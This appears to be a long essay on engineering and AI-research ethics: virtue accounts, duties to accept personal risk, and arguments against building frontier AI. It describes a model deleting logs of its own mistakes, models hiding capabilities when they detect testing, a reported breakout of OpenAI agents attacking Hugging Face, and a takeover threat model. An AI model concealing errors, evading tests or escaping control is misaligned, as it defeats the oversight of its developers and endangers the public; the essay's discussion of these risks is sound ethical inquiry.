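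An act may be virtuous without being a duty. If a good doctor would treat the patient, a doctor who refuses may have done wrong, or he may only have fallen short of an ideal. In *Caring for risky patients*, written after the SARS epidemic had killed health workers, Tomlinson (2008) found the usual arguments for a duty to treat inadequate. He prefers to speak of virtues and ideals, because duty alone can't capture everything that matters in such harrowing circumstances. *Case and Commentary* (2004), which concerns a doctor's risk in a terrorist attack, treats giving up his life for another person as more than duty requires. But he may still need courage to enter the examination room and take some risk.

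The virtue account therefore gives much stronger support to a duty to accept some risk than to a duty to accept any particular amount. A doctor who would never risk infection could hardly practise medicine. But nobody can tell from the purpose of medicine alone whether he must accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death or a one-in-ten chance.

Ines's relation to the people in the hospital is like a doctor's relation to a stranger with HIV. She has no contract with them, and any right they have to protection may be mainly a claim against the government. But if her work is partly meant to benefit people like them, doing it well may include risking her job for their sake.

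### What rules leave out of engineering

In *The Good Engineer*, the philosopher Charles Harris (2008) argues that engineering ethics has relied too heavily on rules about what not to do. He thinks such rules can't adequately account for sensitivity to risk, awareness of the social context of technology, respect for nature, or commitment to the public good. He argues that virtues suit these parts of good engineering better, because they leave more room for judgement and depend on what motivates the engineer.

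Sensitivity to risk is the clearest case. A rule can require an engineer to report the dangers she notices, but it can't usefully require her to notice the ones she has overlooked. Karim's codes could guide him only after he asked whether anyone had checked that the network was closed. Another evaluator could have obeyed every prohibition in them without thinking to ask. Davis could fairly reply that the paramountcy clause is not a prohibition and already requires engineers to care about safety, but an engineer who does care will notice more dangers to which the clause applies.

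In *Engineering Ethics Education at Texas A&M*, Harris accepts that perhaps 80 per cent of the NSPE code concerns preventing harm. He calls this part preventive ethics and contrasts it with aspirational ethics, which is about using technology to improve people's lives. Bernard Amadei, a civil engineer and guest lecturer, told Harris's class about seeing a little girl carrying water home from a village well. No code would have condemned Amadei for doing nothing, but he knew that undergraduates could build a system to purify the water and bring it to her, and the encounter helped lead him to found Engineers Without Borders.

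Someone who wants to improve people's lives has reasons to take risks as well as to avoid them. Ines's manager could appeal to aspirational ethics too, since he thinks the model will speed up medical research.

ENR's *Your Practice Is Your Ethics* derives the virtues of an engineer from the purpose of engineering, which is the material well-being of all people. Engineers serve this purpose by assessing, managing and communicating risk. The internal goods of their work include safety, sustainability and efficiency, and to achieve these they need objectivity, care and honesty, along with practical judgement. The structural engineer Schmidt (2014) develops a similar approach in *Changing the Paradigm for Engineering Ethics*. Care is a surprising inclusion, because many people expect engineers to keep feelings out of calculations. In its support, Structure magazine questions whether an engineer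 who was completely indifferent to the people affected could hold their safety paramount.

Even engineers disagree about what well-being is. Harris complains that the engineering profession promises to promote well-being without explaining what it is. The US National Academy of Engineering ranked electrification the greatest engineering achievement of the twentieth century, but the Amish avoid connecting their homes to the grid because they think it endangers their communities. Engineers can usually do their work without settling the dispute, since both sides want bridges that don't collapse.

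### The purpose of AI research

It is hard to say which traits make a good AI researcher because researchers have different aims. Some want to understand intelligence, some to build useful software, and some to make systems that can do nearly all human work. If the purpose is knowledge, a good researcher is curious and publishes freely, but providing safe tools may require her to be cautious and sometimes secretive.

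People who think nobody should now build frontier AI can accept Oakley and Cocking's condition but deny that work on frontier models meets it. On their view, asking what makes a good pretraining engineer is a little like asking what makes a good executioner, and a good person would leave the job. Researchers who stay usually think the work can serve health, knowledge or safety. The virtue account can't settle this disagreement, because it applies only if the work meets the condition, and the two groups disagree about whether it does.

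Even agreement on a purpose might not be enough. In *A Method in Search of a Purpose*, Arras (2001) criticises attempts to derive medical ethics from the aims of medicine. He argues that the more ambitious attempts ignore values from outside medicine, violate norms of justice and fail to show why medical values should bind anyone. For instance, a doctor devoted entirely to health might want to spend a country's whole budget on hospitals, and the purpose of medicine would give him no reason to leave money for schools. Similarly, a researcher devoted to knowledge would need some other reason not to put strangers at risk for it.

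In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) avoids the question of purpose by starting from existing guidelines. He took the principles from surveys of published AI guidelines and grouped them by the trait that would lead someone to follow them without a rule. For example, a just person will tend to build systems that don't discriminate, and an honest one will tend to disclose technical flaws. He found that four basic virtues covered all the common principles, and added prudence and fortitude to help people act on those four.

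| Virtue | Hagendorff's meaning | What it might lead Karim to do |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Acting without prejudice or favouritism | Check whether a model fails more often for some groups |
| Honesty | Openness about methods and mistakes | Report the failed trials along with the successful ones |
| Responsibility | Feeling accountable even when many people share the work | Not assume that another team will catch the problem |
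| Care | Awareness of others' needs and the will to meet them | Ask who could get hurt |
| Prudence | Understanding one's own biases | Notice that he wants the model to pass |
| Fortitude | Keeping to one's ideals under pressure | Speak up when his manager is impatient |

The method is practical, but it bases the virtues on the guidelines, so the virtues will tend to have the same omissions. Hagendorff observes that the principles people stress most, such as fairness and privacy, concern problems that already have many technical solutions. He suspects that ethics initiatives largely reaffirm what the industry is doing anyway. If few guidelines address whether a company should build a system at all, traits that would make people follow them may not help Ines with that question either.

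MacIntyre's claim that every practice needs honesty, justice and courage is a better starting point, because it supports a duty of honesty even if people disagree about the purpose of AI research. Researchers who fake their test results will fail whether that purpose is knowledge, profit or human benefit. The right amount of caution does depend on the purpose, because people who most want to make discoveries will accept more danger.

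### What stops people acting on their virtues

Knowing about ethics seems to do little to improve people's conduct. Hagendorff cites research in which ethics professors behaved no better than other academics, and blames bounded ethicality, the biases and pressures that keep people from acting on their values. People overestimate how ethical they are, and they predict that they will do the right thing but then don't. They also talk themselves out of their moral concerns. An engineer may describe a break-in as an "unexpected network interaction", point out that a competitor has done worse, or tell himself that the decision belonged to the whole team.

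Money, deadlines, colleagues and bosses add to the pressure. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* warns that AI practitioners without fortitude may notice a problem and be afraid to mention it, or may give up their doubts to protect their careers. Researchers may also have had little chance to practise speaking up. The PhD students at the Stanford AI Lab (SAIL) wrote that nobody had explicitly taught or encouraged them to talk openly about ethics. Aristotle thought that people become brave by doing brave things, much as they learn an instrument by playing it. If he was right, researchers who have never dissented before are badly prepared to start just before a major release.

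Philosophers such as Gilbert Harman and John Doris go further and conclude from experiments on pressure that circumstances shape conduct far more than character does. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk. Each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. Whether their talk was about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference.

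If running a few minutes late can make future priests less likely to help a stranger, a release date may affect Karim in a similar way. The experiment was small, however, and some findings of this kind have not held up. Hagendorff cites one in which people became more generous after holding something warm, but another group repeated the study with a much larger sample and found no such effect. The hurried students also weren't necessarily callous, since someone was waiting for them and they may have felt torn.

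Defenders of virtue ethics reply that virtues are "practically intelligent forms of responsiveness to reasons", as Structure magazine describes them, rather than fixed habits of behaviour. On this view, we should look at what a person notices and cares about, as well as what he does. This answers the objection to the theory, because a truly caring person might have stopped for the man in the doorway, and a minority of those in a hurry did. But it doesn't help an AI company much, because if few people stay virtuous under a deadline, the company can't make its models safe just by hiring good people.

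The company can change the circumstances, though. In an experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, 26 of 40 volunteers followed orders to give a stranger what they thought were severe electric shocks, up to the maximum. In a later version, two people working with Milgram posed as volunteers and refused to go on, and only 4 of the 40 real volunteers went to the maximum. Karim will probably find it easier to object if a second evaluator also has to sign and can back him up. Setting the release date only after the evaluators have finished would also help.

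Penalties are a less reliable remedy. Hagendorff warns that people may treat a fine as a price. In one experiment, Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents then came late. He recommends that people commit publicly to their ideals, and that companies give them time to discuss difficult cases before they face a real one.

### Whether to sign

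A month after the network test, Karim's team evaluates a model that the company plans to release on Friday. In 4 of 500 trials, the model deleted a log that recorded its own mistake, and nobody can explain why. Karim's manager asks him to sign a form stating that the team has no unresolved safety concerns.

The statement is false, so signing it as it stands would be dishonest, and Karim doesn't need a rule about deleted logs to see that he shouldn't. He could sign a corrected version that described the four trials. But honesty doesn't settle whether the company should release the model, since the company could release it with everyone fully informed.

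Humility affects how much Karim should claim. A University of Notre Dame essay on engineering uses the philosopher Shannon Vallor's account of humility, which includes recognising the limits of one's understanding of complex systems. Four failures in 500 trials is 0.8 per cent, but with so few failures the true rate could easily be 0.2 or 2 per cent, even if the trials resemble real use. At 0.8 per cent, a million tasks a day would mean about 8,000 deleted logs. Karim should therefore distrust anyone who calls the problem negligible. He should also distrust his own suspicion that the model is hiding its mistakes, because it may just have learned to tidy up files. Humility gives him a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself favour releasing the model or holding it back.

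Courage is even less decisive. Structure magazine's *The Moral Virtues of Engineering* describes a courageous engineer as neither too conservative nor too confident, so objecting to everything doesn't count as brave. Karim needs some courage to tell his manager that he won't sign. Suppose he refuses, and the executives release the model on Friday with somebody else's signature. He could resign, giving up his salary and perhaps his career in AI. Or he could stay, put up with colleagues who blame him for the argument and friends who call him complicit, and object again next time. Either choice can take courage, but either can also be cowardly, since he might leave to escape an unpleasant argument or stay for fear of losing his income. The executives might also think they are brave for releasing a useful product that critics will attack.

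Karim therefore needs practical wisdom, the ability to judge what the other virtues require in a particular case. Harris taught engineering students two methods that make this ability more concrete. In the first, which he called line drawing, Karim would compare his case with cases that are easy to judge. He should clearly oppose the release if the model had sent a customer's files to a stranger, and he clearly shouldn't if it had misspelled a word in the log. The deleted logs have hurt nobody, like the misspelling, but people rely on logs to discover other failures, so the case is closer to the leaked files than it first appears.

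Harris's other method is to look for a creative middle way, a solution that at least partly respects each important consideration. The company could release the model but not let it delete files, or give it to a few customers who know about the problem while the team looks for the cause. Customers would get most of the benefit on Friday, and Karim could sign an accurate form. He would still have to test that the restriction worked.

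If the executives reject any compromise, he has to decide whether to leave. A wise person in his position would ask whether his earlier objections had changed anything, who would replace him, and whether his presence was helping the company give people unwarranted reassurance. He might also ask whether he could do this work and keep his integrity, a question the philosopher Bernard Williams raised with his story of a chemist offered a job in weapons research.

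Bloch doubts that virtue ethics can resolve the hardest questions in medicine, such as euthanasia or how to allocate scarce resources, and the decision to stay or leave is hard to resolve in the same way. Two honest, brave and sensible evaluators could choose differently on the same evidence, and an observer who calls one of them unwise may only disagree with the choice. The account gives much firmer guidance about the form. Whatever Karim decides about his job, he shouldn't sign a statement he knows to be false, and his colleagues can check whether he signed one.

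## Duties from a bargain with society, and how much personal risk they require

Karim may lose his job if he refuses to sign a false form. Honesty and courage give him reasons to take that risk, but they don't tell him how much he has to give up. On another view, personal risk is part of the price that professionals pay for what society has given them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Society gives the members of a profession valuable things, such as subsidised training, research money, freedom to run their own affairs or a monopoly on the work.
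2. People who accept such benefits owe society a fair return.
3. A fair return includes doing the profession's work when it is dangerous, because society has come to depend on the profession for it.
4. So members of the profession must accept some personal risks that other people may decline.

Nozick's loudspeaker objection has little force against the second premise here, because doctors apply for their licences. The third premise is most convincing when the profession has a monopoly. A state that lets only licensed doctors treat the sick discourages everyone else from learning how, so it has nobody else to call on in an epidemic.

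### Five grounds for a doctor's duty to treat

Philosophers have argued about this bargain most thoroughly in medicine. Malm and colleagues start from everyone's ordinary duty to help in an emergency, and point out that a role can demand more. A lifeguard on duty may have to swim into a riptide when a sunbather would not, though she needn't pull a swimmer from the mouth of a great white shark. They ask whether anything gives health workers in general this stronger duty during an influenza pandemic, when hospitals might need them to work long shifts, stay in quarantine and do jobs outside their specialty.

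Express consent is the best ground they found for a duty to treat. Suppose an infectious disease specialist signs a contract with a public hospital that requires her to treat contagious patients and provides extra pay for time in quarantine and care for her children. She clearly has a duty to treat those patients. But few health workers have such a contract, and many took their jobs when hardly anyone worried about epidemics.

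Defenders of a wider duty often appeal to implied consent, arguing that doctors and nurses accept the danger of infection by taking the job, as firefighters accept the danger of fire. Malm and colleagues reply that people don't agree to a danger just because it is common in their line of work. Women who took jobs in companies with a long history of sexual discrimination, for example, did not consent to it. Treating the sick, unlike discrimination, is a legitimate part of medicine, but a dermatologist may have chosen her field partly because it was safe. Silence also counts as consent only if people know they are being asked to consent. Doctors can hardly have consented to a duty they didn't think they had, and in one survey of American doctors, only slightly more than half of those who replied thought they had a duty to treat patients in an outbreak of an unknown and possibly deadly disease.

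A third argument for the duty is that special training makes a doctor's help more valuable and sometimes safer to give. Malm and colleagues think this argument either extends the duty to too many people or gives doctors no special duty. If ability alone creates the duty, it also falls on a doctor who lost her licence for fraud, and an unusually compassionate painter would have to give up art to work in a hospice. If training matters only because it makes helping safer, trained people have the same duty as everyone else. For example, a very tall man may have to wade into a river to save a child when a very short woman may not, because the water is less dangerous for him, but he doesn't have to accept more danger than she does.

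Malm and colleagues rank reciprocity, the bargain with society, second to express consent as a basis for duty. An American doctor may have attended a public university, learned from publicly funded research and earned more because licensing keeps competitors out. If she accepts these benefits but stays at home in an epidemic, she is a free rider. But the benefits vary widely. Nurses gain less from licensing than doctors do, and some doctors trained abroad at another country's expense. If the duty grew with the benefits, a hospital might have to let nurses go home earlier than doctors. It would be simpler to set a threshold, so that everyone in a group that has received enough owes the full duty. But then a doctor in her first week would owe as much as one who has had thirty years of high pay, even though she hasn't yet received the same benefits.

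The last ground for a duty to accept risk is an oath or professional code, but oaths tend to be vague, and codes bind only the people who accept them. Only about a quarter of American doctors belonged to the American Medical Association, and its code no longer told doctors to face epidemics at the risk of their lives, as it once had. Reviewers who read 61 professional codes found that eight gave members specific directions about a duty to treat.

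Because none of the five grounds is enough to establish a duty in a pandemic, Malm and colleagues want governments and hospitals to ask more people to accept an explicit duty, and often to pay them for it. Some workers in Galveston, Texas, for example, promise to report for work if a hurricane hits. They receive compensation and arrange care for their children and pets in advance.

Malm and colleagues reached this verdict partly because they were looking for a duty that would cover everyone needed to keep a health system running, including laundry and front-desk staff. They accept that a ground that fails for laundry staff may still bind a particular doctor. Anyone asking what one person owes can therefore still apply the five grounds case by case.

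### One in a thousand or one in two hundred

In *Balancing the duty to treat with the duty to family*, written early in the Covid pandemic, McConnell (2020) tried to determine how much risk the duty to treat covers. He estimated that about 20 per cent of front-line health workers would catch the virus at work and that about 0.6 per cent of those infected would die, which gives a risk of death of 0.12 per cent, or roughly one in a thousand. He judged that even the weak duty of a social care worker required her to accept that risk, since she would save several patients. Without protective equipment, a front-line worker would almost certainly catch the virus, so her risk of death would rise to about one in 200. McConnell thought that even a physician's strong duty did not require accepting that much risk. *‘Your country needs you’*, which also discusses staffing during Covid, likewise expresses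 doubt that doctors' duties include compulsory work at high risk.

McConnell offers these limits as his own estimates and doesn't derive them from a principle, so he could not show that someone whose intuition put the limit at one in 5,000 was mistaken. His comparison between jobs is better supported, because he accepts the proportional form of reciprocity, under which a specialist whom society has treated well owes more than a care worker whom it has treated badly.

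McConnell also counts the risk to the worker's family. A front-line nurse might live with his 80-year-old father. If the nurse has a 20 per cent chance of infection, and 15 per cent of infected people his father's age die, he could have as much as a 3 per cent chance of bringing home an infection that kills his father. That is 25 times the nurse's own 0.12 per cent risk of dying. He can bravely accept the risk to himself, but he would be imposing the larger one on his father. McConnell thinks a duty to an extremely vulnerable relative can override the duty to treat, although the worker should then compensate society, perhaps by working without pay after the epidemic.

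Kirsch, a doctor who had worked through Ebola in Liberia and nearly two years of Covid, replied in *Heroism is Not a Plan*, rejecting all five grounds. His special training in protecting himself from Covid was five half-hour videos and some suggestions for reusing his mask. Health workers other than doctors and nurses earned a median of $13.48 an hour, so any benefit they owed society for was small. If there was a bargain, he thought society had broken it by leaving workers without protective equipment and cutting their pay.

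Kirsch also argued that hospitals can't rely on duty to find staff. In one survey of health workers in New York City, 84 per cent said they would come to work after an accident or attack with many casualties, but only 48 per cent said they would during a SARS outbreak. He wanted hospitals to make the work safer first and then reward the remaining risk. Workers would get hazard pay, and compensation for illness or death would not require proof of where they caught the disease.

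The surveys are good evidence about staffing, but they only weakly support claims about duty because people often fail to do what they ought to. Kirsch's complaint about the broken bargain is more directly relevant to duty. If hospitals could have supplied masks and didn't, they can't fairly demand that nurses make up for it by risking their lives. *Pandem-ethics* reports a related worry from the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol, that the phrase "duty to treat" can be used to intimidate workers.

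McConnell and Kirsch disagree less than Kirsch's tone suggests. Kirsch reports McConnell as saying that health workers at every level must work if the risk is one in a thousand, but McConnell said this before accounting for the burden of protecting their families. McConnell also called for extra incentives, and he later co-wrote the article on hazard pay and no-fault compensation that Kirsch draws on.

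### Scientists who went first

Like doctors, scientists receive public money and a great deal of freedom, but they have no monopoly, since anyone may do physics without a licence. Society also rarely needs scientists to face physical danger the way it needs nurses to care for contagious patients. Green (2004), in *Physician-Scientists and Social Responsibility*, describes how the AMA extended what it calls medicine's social contract to laboratory research. The resulting duties concern danger to others. Physicians who do research should consider how someone could misuse their findings, help to write the rules for risky work, and take no part in research that would directly contribute to biological or chemical weapons.

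Some scientists have treated personal danger as part of the job. In 1900 Jesse Lazear was in Havana with a US Army commission investigating whether mosquitoes spread yellow fever. While he was collecting blood from patients, a mosquito settled on him and he let it feed. He died twelve days later. *News and Notes*, a column in a medical journal of the time, said his sacrifice had proved that mosquitoes carry the disease, but he had been working among yellow fever patients and might have been infected some other way. To prove it, the commission needed controlled experiments on volunteers. *The Yellow Fever Experiments in Havanna* (1901) doubted that the medical profession would approve of such experiments, although it did not object to people risking a mild infection to gain immunity.

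The Nuremberg Code, which American judges issued in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors, prohibits experiments when there is reason to believe they will kill or disable someone, with a tentative exception for those in which the experimenters are also subjects. The legal scholar George Annas, cited in *Self-censorship* (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025), traces this exception to the American prosecutors' need for a rule that would condemn the Nazi doctors but not their own government, whose experiments, including those in Havana, had also knowingly risked lives. Annas rejects the exception because a researcher's participation does nothing to justify a deadly experiment. No country ever adopted the Code as law, according to *Evolution of informed consent in research*, but the argument for the exception is still tempting.

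Annas is right about justification, though an experimenter who goes first provides some evidence of safety, since she has a strong motive to check the equipment. But she can't consent for anyone else. The physicists at Trinity would have died with everyone else if the test had ignited the atmosphere, but that gave them no right to impose the risk on others. AI developers who point out that they and their children would also suffer in a catastrophe may be showing that they are sincere, but not that the rest of us should accept the risk.

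The bargain also does not seem to require scientists to experiment on themselves. In *Beyond voluntary consent*, Fethe (1993) supports Hans Jonas's view that nobody has a duty to volunteer for medical experiments outside widespread medical emergencies. But Fethe criticises Jonas's further view that researchers looking for volunteers should turn first to people who identify with the project, which would often mean the researchers themselves.

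A scientist may still choose to be the first subject. Pugh and colleagues would ask how large the risk is, whether she could reduce it, whether more research beforehand would help, whether the likely benefit is worth the risk, and whether the experiment could endanger other people. The virologist Beata Halassy's self-experiment meets these criteria fairly well. She had her own recurrent breast cancer injected with viruses grown in her laboratory, including a strain used in measles vaccines, and her oncologist monitored her throughout. Live viruses can spread to people nearby, but these were mild.

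Experimenters can also lose their jobs. In 1929 Werner Forssmann threaded a catheter through a vein in his arm into his heart and took an X-ray to prove it. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* recounts that his employer dismissed him and that he won a Nobel Prize in 1956.

### Slotin's screwdriver

On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues at Los Alamos how to bring a ball of plutonium close to a chain reaction. According to the Nuclear Museum, he was teaching the method to Alvin Graves, his planned replacement. Slotin lowered half a beryllium shell towards the other half, which held the plutonium. Beryllium reflects neutrons back into the plutonium, so the reaction grew as the gap narrowed and would run out of control if the shell closed.

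Spacers normally kept the halves of the shell apart. According to APS News' *May 21, 1946* (2014), Slotin liked to remove them and hold the gap open with a screwdriver. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* relays Patrick Cleary's account that Slotin was prying the halves apart with the screwdriver to take the spacers out. The shell closed, and the plutonium released a burst of radiation. Slotin knocked the halves apart and tried to shield the others with his body. He died nine days later.

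Slotin had seen a colleague, Harry Daghlian, die after an accident with the same plutonium nine months earlier, and Enrico Fermi had warned him that he would be dead within a year if he kept working this way. The war was over, so urgency couldn't justify the risk. Leaving the spacers in place would have removed most of the danger. After his death the laboratory switched to remotely operated machines, so nobody needed to stand over the plutonium. Slotin was brave when the shell closed, but his duty to society didn't require him to take out the spacers. He had a duty to decline that risk, especially with other people in the room.

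A much smaller sacrifice by the physicist Robert Wilson might have saved him. Wilson had once watched a member of the same group stack cubes of a uranium compound while the neutron counter that should have warned them was off because its power supply had burnt out. He complained furiously to Oppenheimer, but he had to leave for the Trinity site the next day and let the matter drop. He later believed that he might have saved both Daghlian and Slotin by pursuing it, which would have taken some time and perhaps another unpleasant conversation with his boss.

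### What an AI researcher might have to give up

AI researchers seldom face radiation or infection. They risk income, career and legal safety, usually because they decline to do something or report it. This limits the comparison with medicine's duty to treat, which is a duty to help people. Ines's first duty is not to harm them. That duty doesn't depend on a bargain with society, and it can require people to give up a lot. A van driver who will be sacked if he is late must not drive through a crowd to keep his job. If Ines thinks that starting the run would be reckless, she must refuse, even if a nurse with as much to lose could stay at home.

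The bargain matters more when a researcher could prevent a harm that she isn't causing. Suppose Karim has no part in Ines's training run but learns that the company's security team has never reviewed it. He can email the head of security at little risk to himself, so he ought to. If the head of security does nothing, Karim could take internal documents to a regulator, but he might break a confidentiality agreement, lose his job and find that other AI companies won't hire him. Whether he ought to take that risk depends on which of the five grounds his duty rests on.

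The researcher's company could get his express consent in advance through a contract that makes reporting certain dangers to a named outside body part of his job, forbids the company to punish him for it and promises to pay his legal costs. He would then be in much the same position as the specialist at the public hospital. An ordinary employment contract does none of this, and one with a broad confidentiality clause may discourage him from reporting.

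Karim implicitly consented to some friction when he became an evaluator, because the job involves giving managers bad news, much as an emergency room nurse accepts some risk of infection. But he did not agree to let the company sack him for honest reports. Such sackings may be common, but they are no more a legitimate part of evaluation than discrimination is of office work. The engineer who maintains the payroll system has not consented even to the friction.

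Karim's training may put him in the position of the bystander beside the drowning child, so he has to speak up. But by Malm and colleagues' reasoning, his expertise doesn't oblige him to sacrifice more than anyone else would. The three codes that cover his work don't specify how much a member must be willing to lose.

The reciprocity argument is weaker for Karim than for a doctor. The public may have paid for part of his education and for some of the research behind modern AI. It also gives AI companies considerable freedom to decide what to build, but this mostly benefits the companies and the people who run them. Karim has no monopoly, because anyone may call himself an AI researcher. Most of what he has gained comes from his employer, so if he owes something in return, it might be loyalty to the company. The argument fits executives better, because they decide what their companies build.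 It also better fits professors whose salaries and laboratories the public pays for.

None of these grounds clearly requires Karim to wreck his career over a one-in-a-thousand danger to a single hospital. If he does so anyway, he probably goes beyond his duty. A much greater danger should change his answer. Malm and colleagues accept that everyone's ordinary duty to help may grow in a social crisis, and Jonas made an exception for widespread emergencies. If Karim had good evidence that the run would probably kill a thousand people and that his documents would stop it, few of us would excuse him for keeping quiet to protect his salary.

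### Whether high pay and rare skills raise the duty

High pay does little to strengthen the argument that AI researchers owe society something in return for what it gives them. Doctors earn more partly because society uses licensing to limit who can practice medicine, but AI researchers earn a lot because companies compete for people with rare skills. A researcher's pay matters more because it can make refusing unsafe work less of a hardship.

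Salary alone is a poor guide to how much personal risk a researcher is obliged to take. Imagine two researchers who each earn $400,000 a year. One spends $100,000 a year, has saved $600,000 and gets messages from recruiters every week. She could live for six years without working. The other supports his parents and lives in the United States on a work visa, so if he lost his job, he may have about two months to find a new employer or leave the country. Refusing the same work would put him at far greater risk. She can therefore have a stronger duty to refuse, even though they do the same job and have received the same benefits from society.

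The fact that nurses risked their lives during Covid doesn't show that well-paid researchers must be ready to lose their careers, because a large loss of money can be worse than a small chance of death. American regulators often value preventing one death at around $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that measure, McConnell's one-in-a-thousand risk is equivalent to losing about $13,000, or twelve days' pay for these researchers, while six months without work would cost each of them $200,000. The comparison is rough, since the $13 million figure reflects what people on ordinary incomes would pay for safety, and someone with large savings suffers less from each dollar she loses.

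Hazard pay compensates people for a particular danger, so high pay could count as researchers' reward for taking such risks if the company had said that was what the money was for. A generous salary with no such terms doesn't amount to consent. The way companies pay can also discourage refusal. If a researcher receives her shares gradually over four years, she may forfeit a fortune by leaving after two. Pugh and colleagues doubt that a large benefit, in itself, stops someone from choosing freely. So she can't say that the shares forced her to start a reckless run, though they do make it costlier for her to report someone else's.

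Kirsch's remedy would work here too. A company or government that wants researchers to report dangers could set up a no-fault fund. Anyone who lost her job within a year of putting a serious safety concern in writing would get six months' pay, without having to prove why the company dismissed her. Some people would file concerns just to qualify, so an independent reviewer would need to reject the frivolous ones. If Karim could count on that money and on legal protection, he would have a much weaker excuse for keeping quiet.

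## The case for refusing to build frontier AI

The accounts of duty so far take one dangerous task at a time, and would let Ines and Karim go on working for their company once it had dealt with their concerns. Some people think that nobody should do this work at all. Their argument runs like this:

1. Building ever more capable AI carries a serious chance of killing a very large number of people, perhaps everyone.
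2. The benefits don't justify taking that chance.
3. So the companies that build it are acting wrongly.
4. It is wrong to contribute knowingly to a serious wrong.
5. So nobody should help to build frontier AI.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström defended the first three steps in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5. He was judging companies and their leaders, not their staff, so the last two steps need other support.

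### Why an AI system might kill everyone

Häggström claims that people can build a machine far better than any human at whatever it takes to gain power over the world, that they may be able to build it soon, and that it may pursue other goals at our expense unless developers succeed in giving it goals that match human ones. He thinks the first claim follows if evolution left humans well short of the highest possible intelligence and a computer can do the same information processing as a brain. He grants that the timing is much more open to dispute.

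The claim about goals draws on two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine need not have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different goals would often seek the same means. For example, a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them if it had more computers and no one turned it off.

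Häggström adds that existing models have misbehaved badly despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. More evidence of this has emerged since he wrote. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (NDTV, *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, 2026). The attack is good evidence that developers can't yet control their models reliably, but much weaker evidence that a model would try to kill anyone.

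### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to rise, and the driver suggests jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes, but any sensible passenger would refuse because it carries a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, and points out three differences. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. The possible benefits and harms are both far larger, because a new model could help millions of customers and an AI that seized control could kill eight billion people. And the driver asked his passengers, while Altman hasn't asked the people he would put at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

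The second difference doesn't obviously point that way, since a useful model could do far more good than a slightly shorter taxi ride. But a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than now occur from all causes in a year. A model with that risk would have to do an extraordinary amount of good to justify it.

Not knowing the probability doesn't by itself favour restraint either, because the true figure could be below 1 per cent as well as above it. Häggström's answer is to place the burden of proof on developers. He puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages and accepts that others may contest his judgment, but he holds that developers must show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model, rather than the public having to show that it is large. NASA's contractors normally worked under a similar rule, until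 the night before the Challenger launch.

Developers try to meet this burden with evaluations like Karim's, but Häggström gives three reasons why evaluations can't meet it. First, no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter once the public has it. Second, a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Third, testers have to run a model to test it, so some of the danger comes before the results. The second problem is no longer hypothetical. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* that models knowing when someone is testing them is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". The attack on Hugging Face is an example of the third.

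Critics can object that nobody could prove a new technology safe. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, pointed out in a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs permission to unleash the printing press, electric power or cars. He also recalled the campaigners of the 1970s and 1980s who felt certain they were saving the world from nuclear power. In his view, they made it so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which led to today's climate crisis. If he is right, demanding too much proof can also do great harm. Häggström has a partial reply, since he asks developers to show only that the risk is small, and neither a printing press nor a power station could have killed everyone.

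### Eight thousand expected deaths

Häggström wouldn't object to a model with one chance in a million trillion trillion of ending civilisation. He thinks crossing a street is more likely to set off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. One chance in a million is a harder case, because multiplied by eight billion people it comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

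Häggström gives the figure of 8,000 expected deaths great weight but doesn't rest his case on it. It is an average over many imaginary gambles, and in any single gamble either nobody or everybody would die. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can also lead to absurd conclusions. If a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet, and you think there is one chance in a billion that he can do it, keeping your wallet means 1,000 expected deaths, but hardly anyone would hand it over. Decision theorists have argued for years about what, if anything, is wrong with this kind of reasoning, which goes back to Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God. Häggström therefore won't declare a one-in-a-million gamble forbidden because of the calculation alone, or say exactly how large a benefit would justify it.

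Häggström also leaves out future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conservatively estimated that ten thousand trillion people could still live on Earth. If we count them, a one-in-a-million risk comes to ten billion expected deaths. Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning but calls it an impractical detour when AI may threaten people who are already alive.

His own estimate makes both calculations unnecessary. A risk of 10 per cent or more isn't tiny, so the puzzle about the stranger doesn't arise, and the death of everyone now alive is bad enough without counting their descendants. But this means his argument depends heavily on the estimate. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million is left with the figure of 8,000 deaths and the unresolved dispute about what it means.

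### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In the same post, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for humanity learning the answers to all its greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2 per cent.

Some readers took Aaronson's Faust parameter, the 2 per cent risk of extinction he would accept, for a forecast. In a second post, in March 2023, he distinguished the two and gave an actual estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, which coincidentally was also about 2 per cent. Häggström treats the Faust parameter as a rule for when to stop, so that Aaronson would let AI development continue as long as the risk of extinction stayed below 2 per cent. But the original bargain was for a much greater reward than most AI products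 offer, and a person could accept it and still refuse to take the same risk for a better coding assistant.

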